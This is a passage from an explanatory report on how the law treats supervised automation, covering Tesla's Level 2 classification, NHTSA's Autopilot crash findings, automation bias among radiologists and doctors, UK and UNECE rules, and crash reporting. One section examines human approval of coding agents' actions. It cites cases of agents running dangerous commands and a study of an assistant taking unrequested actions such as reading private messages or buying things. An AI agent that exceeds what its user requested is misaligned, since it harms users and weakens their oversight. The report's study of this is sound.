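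Tesla told the same inquiry that the outage had affected none of its cars and that they had completed every ride. It credited the software, which is trained to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and added that the driver could have taken over at any time. It didn't say how often drivers did, so the commission can't tell from that answer whether the software or the drivers handled the dark junctions.

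### The argument about names

Tesla opposed a rule on words such as "robotaxi", arguing mainly that California already had laws against misleading advertising and a DMV willing to enforce them. The DMV's case against Tesla is the best test of that claim.

An administrative law judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. In December 2025 the California DMV adopted the judge's findings but permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect. On 17 February 2026 the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced that Tesla had stopped using the name in its California marketing and would keep both licences.

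The existing law worked, as Tesla said it would, but slowly. The advertising in question began in May 2021, the DMV filed its accusations in November 2023, and the hearing took place in July 2025. Customers were still seeing the name "Autopilot" in Tesla's marketing more than four years after that advertising began, and the company avoided suspension by changing its wording. Waymo's proposal would instead tell carriers in advance which words they can't use. Tesla called that redundant, but a ban on three specific words is much quicker to apply than a general ban on misleading people.

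### Where the Level 2 question stands

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) has not answered this question. In January 2026 it asked the parties what riders should know about Level 2 services and whether to restrict terms such as "robotaxi". The ride-hailing company Lyft replied that Level 2 cars should stay outside the autonomous-vehicle programmes, and Tesla agreed.

The CPUC's proposed decision of 4 September 2026 covers exemptions from charter-carrier rules, the return of suspended permits, public disclosure of operational design domains, airport service and cars built without driver controls. It leaves the question of unaccompanied children to a later decision. It does not resolve any issues about Level 2 service, and the proceeding remains open.

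A proposed decision has no legal effect until the commissioners vote for it, and they could not vote on this one before 8 October. They may have adopted it on 3 December. *加州机场放开自动驾驶接送，第一次坐要注意啥？* (驾驶美学, 2026) reported a unanimous vote that day on airport rules that resemble those in the proposal. The article is labelled as AI-generated and doesn't name the proceeding, so it is weak evidence that the commission adopted this text. *特斯拉没进加州自动驾驶许可名单，还能跑机场吗？* (洗车日, 2026), which has the same label, adds that Tesla is on none of the commission's lists of autonomous permit holders and serves San José's airport under its charter permit. The September proposal would not change that arrangement if adopted.

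### Mercedes moved to the lighter side

Mercedes at first accepted the more heavily regulated category. In 2023 the California DMV gave it a deployment permit for Drive Pilot, its Level 3 traffic-jam system. Mercedes has since dropped Drive Pilot in favour of MB.Drive Assist Pro, a Level 2 system.

The result looks odd from a regulator's point of view, because Mercedes needed state approval for the system that handled only motorway queues but needs no autonomous-vehicle permit for the one that drives through cities. High costs and infrequent use, which analysts blamed for the wider retreat from Level 3, could explain the change without any wish to escape regulation, though legal risk may have played a part. Mercedes also lost a benefit it could offer drivers, because it can no longer tell them that they may watch a film.

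### Three things that look like gaming

People who complain that a firm has dodged the autonomous category may mean that it labeled its car falsely, that the label is accurate but the rule is badly drawn, or that the firm designed the car to fit the rule. Each complaint calls for a different response.

A label is false when it misdescribes the product. The clearest example is Tesla's advertising, which the DMV found made its cars sound more autonomous than they were. Widen and Koopman accused Tesla of the opposite error, classifying software as Level 2 while developing it to work without a driver. Settling that accusation would take internal evidence about Tesla's plans, such as engineering targets and test results. To deal with false labels, a regulator needs the power to demand documents and a penalty large enough to matter, not a new category.

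Tesla's Bay Area cars have a driver who must watch the road, so Level 2 is a defensible description of them. But that label also exempts the service from the reporting duties, even though it had carried passengers on tens of thousands of trips within months. To fix this, the legislature or the commission would have to change what triggers the reports, perhaps to paid rides in which software does most of the driving.

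Lawmakers often want companies to design products to fit a rule. If a carmaker stays out of the more heavily regulated category by adding a camera that shuts the system off when the driver looks away, the rule has made the car somewhat safer. Adding a sentence to the manual to get the same classification is gaming, because the risk stays the same. Mercedes is closer to the first case, because it withdrew drivers' permission to look away.

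Tesla's ride service is harder to classify. The company put a trained person in every car, which is a substantial and costly safeguard if that person reliably catches the software's mistakes. But if the software errs so rarely that the person stops expecting mistakes, that person may add little more protection than the sentence in the manual. Tesla has told the commission how it trains these drivers, but not how often they take over.

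## Can a person supervise a system that is nearly always right?

The drivers in Tesla's ride service must watch the road for long stretches when nothing goes wrong, then react at once when something does. Anyone who supervises an assistive system has a similar job. Psychologists call this sustained watching vigilance. The reaction can fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cited this bias as a reason to regulate some medical software.

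*Unsafe At Any Level*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM by researchers who study automation in aviation and military operations, argues that Level 2 driving gives people a job they are bad at. Engineers automate whatever they can and leave the driver the rest, which is mostly monitoring. According to the article, engineers have known since the 1950s that people can't keep up monitoring for long. If so, supervision should get worse as the software improves, because better software gives the person less to do.

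### The cost of looking for rare errors

A hypothetical example shows why even a conscientious person might stop checking. Suppose a coding agent proposes one harmful command in every 1,000, and checking each command properly takes ten seconds. A user who checks them all spends nearly three hours for each harmful command found. If a better model proposes one harmful command in every 10,000, that rises to almost 28 hours. At $60 an hour, the cost of finding one harmful command rises from $167 to $1,667.

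If a harmful command usually does $500 of damage, careful checking is worth the time with the first model but not with the second. A user who stops reading the commands may therefore be making a sensible choice. But the $500 leaves out losses to other people, such as customers whose records the agent deletes, and a regulator has to care about those too.

The same arithmetic gives firms their best argument. Suppose users of the first model catch half of the harmful commands, while users of the second are so inattentive that they catch only one in twenty. In 10,000 commands, five harmful ones get through with the first model and about one with the second. The product has become roughly five times safer, even though its users now do almost no supervising.

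A regulator could accept all of that and still object to lighter duties, because nearly all of the second product's safety comes from the software. In California, the maker of a Level 2 car doesn't have to show the state that its software is safe enough to rely on alone.

### The Autopilot crashes

The largest body of evidence on drivers comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. It opened an investigation in August 2021 after Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency vehicles stopped at the scenes of earlier crashes. In June 2022 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA22-002.

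NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) describes 16 crashes into emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact. Nobody can do much in that time, but a Level 2 driver should have been watching already, so how long the danger was in view matters more. In the crashes with video, it was in view for an average of eight seconds.

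NHTSA had more detailed data on eleven of these crashes. In all eleven, the car's sensors registered hands on the wheel, yet none of the drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Four of them had received no attention warning during that stretch of Autopilot use. Drivers could pass the car's check for hands on the wheel without watching the road.

The investigation eventually covered 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) set aside 489 of them, for reasons such as missing data or another driver's fault. Of the remaining 467, in 145 the car left a slippery road, and in 111 the driver had unintentionally turned off the automatic steering. In the other 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. Fourteen people died in those 211 crashes.

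According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with timing data, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those 59. Across 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact.

These figures show how supervision fails but not how often. A driver who brakes in time doesn't appear in a crash file, so the same 211 crashes could have come from drivers who caught nearly every mistake or from drivers who caught few. A crash rate would help, but NHTSA found that Tesla's cars mostly reported crashes in which an airbag or similar device deployed. Airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to US police. Tesla's published crash rates typically counted only these more severe crashes, so comparing them with a national figure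 that includes milder ones would make Autopilot look safer than it is.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an industry outlier, because it combined a weak check on drivers' attention with software that people could use almost anywhere. If a driver nudged the wheel, Autopilot resisted and then switched off its steering. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed automatically. Tesla's design therefore probably caused some of the inattention, and a better design might reduce it.

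Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, conceding that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update with stronger warnings. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually be suspended from the steering feature, according to Teslarati, a Tesla news site. When NHTSA closed investigation EA22-002 in April 2024, it opened a new one into whether the remedy worked. One concern was that drivers could opt out of many of the new safeguards, according to The Washington Times (2024).

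Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) now uses a camera inside the car to check whether the driver is watching the road, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). This is a better test than checking for hands on the wheel, but watching the road isn't always enough to supervise the system.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. After half an hour of nearly faultless automated driving, the car in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers hit the object while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. Supervision worked for the other 55, but a safeguard that fails more than a quarter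 of the time is weak protection against a potentially fatal hazard.

### Who takes the blame

When supervision fails, the supervisor is the first candidate for legal blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, and this protects the technology and the company behind it. The assistive category can have this effect if it makes a person responsible for a task that few people can do well.

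The best-known court case on this question is *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. He bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

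Tesla argued that Autopilot was a driver-assistance feature, that it warned every owner to stay alert and that McGee's negligence caused the crash, as Exlitem's *Jury Awards $329M in Fatal Florida Crash* reports. In August 2025 the jury found that a defect in the car was a legal cause of the crash. It assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla.

Tesla, however, was liable for about $243 million of the $329 million total, because the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against the company.

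McGee is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone. He had stopped looking at the road altogether, unlike a careful supervisor whose attention drifts after an hour of monotony, and it seems fair that he carried most of the fault. He also didn't shield Tesla, which the jury found partly at fault. That split resembles NHTSA's 2022 position that a driver's misuse doesn't rule out a defect, particularly when the maker could have foreseen the misuse.

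The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish. A coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry. The Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

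### Doctors given wrong advice

Automation bias also affects radiologists, who don't have to react within seconds as drivers do. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, and showed them a rating for each that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten of these AI ratings were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

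Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%, so experience helped, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Boredom probably doesn't explain this, because nearly a third of the 40 suggestions were wrong.

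In a newer study, radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when an AI failed to flag a cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The radiologists also spent less time looking at those cases. They may have missed some cancers because they took the lack of a flag as a sign that they didn't need to search.

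Language models can mislead doctors in a similar way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, while the group with error-free advice scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

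The average may understate the effect. It covers all six cases, so if both groups did equally well on the three with correct advice, the gap on the other three averaged about 28 points. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some never saw the errors. But because the trial had no group working without AI, it can't show whether doctors who get occasionally wrong advice do worse than doctors who get none.

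*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a much larger trial, the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers, and spent 44% less effort on reading scans. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and the rate of false alarms among healthy women did not rise.

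Both findings can be true. Radiologists may follow an AI into its mistakes and still find more cancers overall, because the AI helps them find more cancers than it causes them to miss. The total matters most to patients. Regulators also need to know where the improvement comes from, because human supervision can't be the main reason for regulating an AI lightly if the supervisor adds little to its accuracy.

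Sánchez also describes a trial in which the doctors trusted GPT-4 too little. Doctors with access to it scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

### Approving an agent's actions

AI agents produce a record of every time the supervisor said yes or no, which car and scanner makers mostly lack. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed this kind of record from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%.

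Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages). Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. It concludes that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because that would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

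That is plausible, and it would be good news for the assistive category, but the reasons for interrupting are less reassuring. The most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). An experienced user may be good at noticing that the agent has misunderstood the task and still miss a command that deletes a database. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder projects.

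Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of whether people catch dangerous actions, run with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, the decline one would expect from vigilance research.

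Auto mode, an automated check that Anthropic was promoting as a replacement for manual approval, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding a human reviewer would have raised the total to 943.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a mistake couldn't destroy anything of theirs, and they might be more careful with their own code. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's other main claim, that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

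Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use. This proves little by itself, because even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were safe. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off, which is more telling.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't always review its actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among the others it was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Developers who knew of security incidents or bad practices involving agents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. The sample isn't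 representative. The answers are also self-reported, though people seldom exaggerate their own carelessness.

Even a careful user couldn't properly judge some prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is inside.

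### Conditions in which supervision works better

People do reject what an agent proposes when they are able to judge it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan arrives before the work starts and describes it in terms the user understands. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect the exact lines of code an agent has changed were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review.

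People also catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gave 113 people from outside the software industry a simulated day with an AI assistant. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve or block every action, based on plain-language descriptions, blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far. That is more than four times the rate among Anthropic's testers, though the tasks differ too much to attribute the whole gap to how common the errors were.

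These findings suggest asking people for approval less often, and only for actions that matter. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents took were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. In the earlier example, a user who checked only those would read eight commands in every 1,000, which would take 80 seconds instead of nearly three hours. However, the estimate relies on an AI model's classification of each action, and some reversible actions, such as copying a file of passwords, can still do lasting harm.

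People don't necessarily answer more carefully when they see fewer prompts. Another group in Yan's experiment first set its own rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data, and mostly chose to have the assistant ask. These people saw about 11 prompts and approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Those who had to review every action individually saw about 18 prompts and approved 40%. Yan added some people to the rule-setting group after random assignment had ended, so the difference needs confirmation. People who had written rules may have felt they had already done the supervising.

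## Who should decide which side of the line a car is on?

A carmaker that classifies its car as Level 2 relies on the driver to catch the software's mistakes, and many drivers fail to do so. In the United States, the carmaker mostly chooses the classification. Governments could instead let a public authority decide, write requirements for each kind of system, or impose the same duties on both sides of the line, while the safety engineer Philip Koopman would move the line.

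### Britain's self-driving test

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary decides whether a car is self-driving. The Act doesn't use the SAE levels. A car passes the Act's test if the maker designed a feature to let it travel autonomously and the car can do so safely and legally. Travelling autonomously means equipment controls the car and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to step in immediately.

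To pass the test, a car must be designed to drive without a person watching, and it must be able to do so. A supervised feature therefore doesn't qualify, even if it has an excellent record. The transport secretary must also write a statement of safety principles, which aims to make authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than average human driving, because the average includes people who are drunk or half asleep.

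Once the transport secretary authorises a car, a named company answers for how it drives. The Act calls this company the authorised self-driving entity. It must have a good reputation, enough money and the competence to keep the car up to the standard while the authorisation lasts. It must also share safety information with the regulator, and withholding or falsifying that information can be a crime.

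Some authorised cars will still need a person who can take over, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge". If such a car misses a temporary speed limit while its user-in-charge is reading, the user commits no speeding offence, because the Act gives them immunity for how the car drives itself. The user must still be fit to drive and remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance. If the car issues a transition demand, a request to take over, the immunity ends when the time allowed for taking over runs out.

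The Act removes a difficulty with Level 3. Under J3016, the person in the driver's seat should react to an evident fault, such as a burst tyre, even if the car issues no request to take over. A user-in-charge who fails to notice the burst tyre isn't criminally liable under the Act for how the car then drives.

The Act also creates two marketing offences. The first is promoting an unauthorised car using terms that the government will list in regulations. The second is promoting such a car in a way likely to make people think it can safely drive itself unmonitored. California took more than four years to get the name "Autopilot" out of Tesla's marketing, and a list of banned terms should let prosecutors act much faster.

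The Act does less to stop a maker from claiming too little. A company could sell a car that drives almost everywhere under supervision, call it driver assistance and never seek authorisation. Its customers would then keep all of a driver's legal responsibilities, and the company would avoid the duties of an authorised entity. The marketing offences make this less profitable, because the company couldn't advertise the car as self-driving, but they don't prevent it.

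Manufacturers have a reasonable complaint that the safety standard, "careful and competent" driving, doesn't specify how many errors per million miles are acceptable. Courts usually judge whether a person met that standard after something has gone wrong, but an engineer needs a number in advance. A company could spend years preparing a case for authorisation without knowing how much evidence would be enough.

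Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but most of the scheme depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government set the second half of 2027 as its target for the full scheme, with small pilots of driverless taxi and bus-like services from spring 2026. No one has therefore yet applied the self-driving test to a disputed car.

### Rules for a function instead of a level

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle regulations that apply across the European Union and in many other countries. One covers Level 2 systems and another covers Level 3 systems, and each sets requirements for a function.

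Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself along its lane and a person takes over on request. The original version, in force since January 2021, applied to motorways at up to 60 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, a record of the regulation's history. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) describes a proposal that raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes. When the car asks the person to take over, it must also switch off any built-in screen they are using for something else, as UNECE explains, but J3016 has no such requirement.

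UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver control assistance systems, which it defines as hardware and software "capable of assisting a driver" with steering and speed on a sustained basis. The introduction equates these systems with Level 2, but the definition doesn't mention levels.

The regulation requires much more than J3016 does. The car must monitor the driver's hands and eyes. If the driver looks away for five seconds, the car must show a warning, and three seconds later it must make the warning stronger. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must begin to stop within another ten seconds. These maximum times add up to 18 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels half a kilometre. A driver who lets this happen more than once can't use the system again until they restart the car.

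UNECE accepts that drivers become less attentive as the software improves, and that monitoring can't directly detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else. The test-track drivers who hit an object while looking straight at it were inattentive in this way. Regulation 171 therefore reduces the danger of poor supervision but doesn't remove it.

A maker still has some choice about which regulation to use. A system that could drive alone can also assist a driver, so the definition of driver assistance doesn't exclude it. But the maker gains less by calling its system driver assistance than it would in California, because an authority must test and approve the system before sale under either regulation.

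### Tesla's approval in Europe

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) has been the hardest test of Regulation 171. *Tesla Assisted Driving*, a German news report by Jakobi, explains that the system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and does not fully comply with the regulation. Tesla therefore needed an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law. Traficom, Finland's transport agency, says this procedure lets a maker sell technology that conflicts with existing requirements if the maker shows that it is at least equally safe.

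The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, granted Tesla's system provisional approval on 10 April 2026. RDW's *Explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands* states that a car with the system "is not self-driving" and that the driver remains responsible. RDW agreed with Tesla on this point but still examined the system for more than 18 months. In the United States, by contrast, makers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them later.

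RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes how RDW examined the system. RDW did more than 1,000 test runs, spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, and used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe. It compared Tesla's test vehicles with recent Teslas that lacked the system, and its own data experts reviewed Tesla's statistics. After the approval, RDW required monthly safety reports from Tesla instead of the usual annual ones.

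By June, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without what RDW called "any relevant incidents". At the average US crash rate that Tesla cites, drivers would have had about 21 crashes over that distance. Zero crashes would be an excellent result if RDW counted every crash, but it didn't explain which incidents it considers relevant. RDW also can't publish all of its evidence because some of what Tesla supplied is commercially sensitive.

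RDW first described the system as safer than other driver assistance systems, but after questions in the Dutch parliament it wrote "at least as safe". The weaker claim is enough for an exemption, but a driver deciding how far to trust the car might care about the difference.

Other EU countries could accept the Dutch approval for their own roads. Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania had done so by 12 June, according to *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026), a letter from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety campaign group. Finland followed in November, according to Euronews' *Finland approves Tesla assisted driving ahead of EU vote* (2026). By early December about a dozen countries had accepted it, most recently Italy.

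Larger countries used their votes on EU-wide approval to get changes. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that pressure from France, Germany and others led Tesla to tighten driver monitoring. Tesla also cut how far above the speed limit drivers could set the car to go, from 50% to 10%. Jakobi adds that this setting now returns to zero whenever the car starts, and that drivers must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h. Regulation 171 bars a default setting above the speed limit, so the reset seems to bring the system closer to the ordinary rule.

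In October 2026 Tesla also renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites but kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" on its US site, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). Regulation 171 already prohibits makers from misleading customers about a system's level of automation. Yet RDW had approved the system in April under a name it had to contradict in its own notice, and Tesla changed the name only when it needed votes.

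EU countries may vote on the proposal on 15 December 2026. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France announced on 4 December that it would vote yes, which helps Tesla considerably because most countries that had accepted the system were small. If the proposal fails, the existing national approvals will lapse after six months, Jakobi reports. The European Commission was still seeking technical changes before the vote.

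A yes vote would also affect other carmakers. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* explains that the Commission would then have to propose changes to Regulation 171 itself. ETSC objects that national officials will make this decision in a closed committee, where outsiders have no formal chance to question the evidence. The objection is serious because much of the evidence is confidential. ETSC also cites a Reuters report from June that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety data. RDW says it verified the data it used.

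Tesla says the rules were out of date. In November 2025 it argued publicly that changing its software to fit them would make the car unsafe or unusable in many situations. Detailed requirements do age quickly, and the Article 39 exemption exists for that reason. Ford also used it to get its hands-free motorway system approved.

UNECE is already loosening the requirements. In January 2026 one of its working parties endorsed changes to Regulation 171 that would let a car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. Drivers could keep their hands off the wheel on motorways but not elsewhere, according to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). ETSC called the result a "grey zone" between assistance and automation. Norway's representative similarly warned that assistance systems might come too close to automated ones, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

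GlobalAutoRegs reports that UNECE's main vehicle forum also adopted a general regulation for automated driving systems in June. As Regulation 171 covers more of the driving, the main difference between cars approved under it and cars approved under the new regulation may be whether a person has to watch.

### Crash reports from both sides

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has a crash-reporting rule that works even when a company misclassifies a system. Since 2021, its Standing General Order has required named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems or systems at Levels 3 to 5. A crash can count if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

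Those 30 seconds matter because software often stops driving just before a crash, as Autopilot typically did before cars hit emergency vehicles. If the order had covered only systems that were on at the moment of impact, a company could have left many of those crashes unreported. Regulation 171 uses a five-second window. If a driver switches the system off eight seconds before a serious crash, the maker must report the crash in the United States but not under the UN regulation.

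The latest amendment to the order took effect in June 2025. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* and NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) set out the current requirements, with deadlines that run from when the company learns of the crash:

| Result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag deploys, or the crash involves a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
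| A tow truck removes the automated car, with none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
| Only lesser property damage | No report | Report the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated car did the hitting |

Suppose a driverless Waymo and a supervised Tesla each scrape a parked car in San Francisco and cause $3,000 of damage. Only Waymo has to report its crash. If each hits a cyclist instead, both companies have to report within five days.

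NHTSA justifies the difference by saying that systems at Levels 3 to 5 do all the driving. It expects about 3,700 reports a year on Level 2 systems, which are in millions of cars, and about 5,400 on the higher levels. Nearly half of those 5,400 are for minor crashes that the maker of a Level 2 system wouldn't have to report.

Under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes reported Level 2 systems as automated ones, or the reverse, according to NHTSA. The regulator still gets the report of a serious crash when a company makes this mistake. A company that deliberately misclassifies its system also gains little, since it has to report the same deaths and injuries.

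The reports are much less useful for comparing systems. Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many miles their cars drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the order alone. Some makers receive data from a car almost immediately after a crash, while others learn of the crash only if the owner complains. A maker with good data may therefore report more crashes than a rival whose cars are more dangerous.

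In Europe, Regulation 171 requires makers to report serious crashes to the authority that approved the system, and the distance driven at least once a year. ETSC nevertheless describes Europe as "driving blind" compared with the United States, because the EU has no central agency that collects reports of these crashes and investigates them. That description is a little unfair given what makers must already report, but NHTSA publishes its crash reports every month, so outsiders can examine them.

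In March 2026 NHTSA proposed to continue the order for another three years. One commenter wanted Level 2 dropped from it altogether. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, asked for five business days instead of five calendar days and questioned the agency's estimate of the work involved. NHTSA estimates 19,208 hours a year across about 110 companies, or roughly 175 hours each. Even twice that would be little work for a carmaker.

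NHTSA rejected these requests in May and left the order unchanged, saying that Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations. It also refused to add mileage, because it uses the order as an early warning of defects and can ask for mileage when it investigates. The agency then asked the White House's Office of Management and Budget for the approval it needs to renew the order for three years. It also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

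A permanent federal rule could affect what states do. NHTSA wants national requirements to replace what it calls an "onerous patchwork" of state ones, while California's regulators are still considering whether to ask for reports on Level 2 ride services. If federal rules replaced state reporting and still left out mileage, crash rates would remain unavailable.

### Moving the line

Koopman's 2024 proposal would regulate "Level 2+" cars, which can handle junctions or motorway interchanges, together with Level 3 cars. The boundary would then depend on what a car can do, which an inspector could check by riding in it. A boundary based on the maker's intent would be harder to check, because finding out that intent might require a court order.

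The change would move several products to the more heavily regulated side, including Tesla's supervised system and Mercedes's MB.Drive Assist Pro, because both turn at junctions. Drive Pilot, which Mercedes has dropped, is already on that side. A car that only keeps its lane and following distance would stay on the less regulated side.

A maker could respond by requiring the driver to tap a lever before each turn, and then argue that the driver was taking the car through the junction. The tap would make the car safer if drivers checked the road first, but people approve routine requests from coding agents with very little thought, and they might do the same at junctions. The proposal also leaves plain lane keeping at Level 2, although three uneventful hours in one motorway lane may be the hardest thing to supervise.

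Barbara Wendling objects to "Level 2+" because the driver is still doing part of the driving. That is a good reason for engineers to keep Levels 2 and 3 apart. It also matters to anyone writing rules for both, because a Level 2+ driver must watch the road while a Level 3 driver may watch a film, so a joint category would still need separate instructions for drivers. But the makers of both could reasonably face the same permit or reporting requirements. Lyft and Tesla opposed a step towards this when they asked California to keep Level 2 cars outside its autonomous-vehicle programmes.

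In 2022 Koopman had suggested a larger change, replacing the six levels with four operating modes based on the person's job. In assistive mode, a person drives with some help. In supervised mode, the car drives and a person watches for its mistakes. In automated mode, nobody has to watch the road, though a person may still have other safety duties. In autonomous mode, the car needs no responsible person.

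These modes would separate two jobs that Level 2 now combines. Someone using a basic lane-keeping system is still driving, while someone in Tesla's ride service mostly watches. A legislator could require strict attention monitoring for the person watching without imposing it on the person driving. Carmakers could fairly object to abandoning a vocabulary that their suppliers and many regulators already use. The levels also record engineering differences that the modes leave out, such as whether a car can always bring itself to a safe stop.

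The maker might still choose the mode. A company that wanted to avoid the duties of automated mode could call its car supervised, just as it can now call it Level 2. It would gain less from doing so if supervised mode carried substantial duties of its own, such as proving that ordinary drivers notice the software's mistakes in time.

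## When does medical software stop being advice and become a device?

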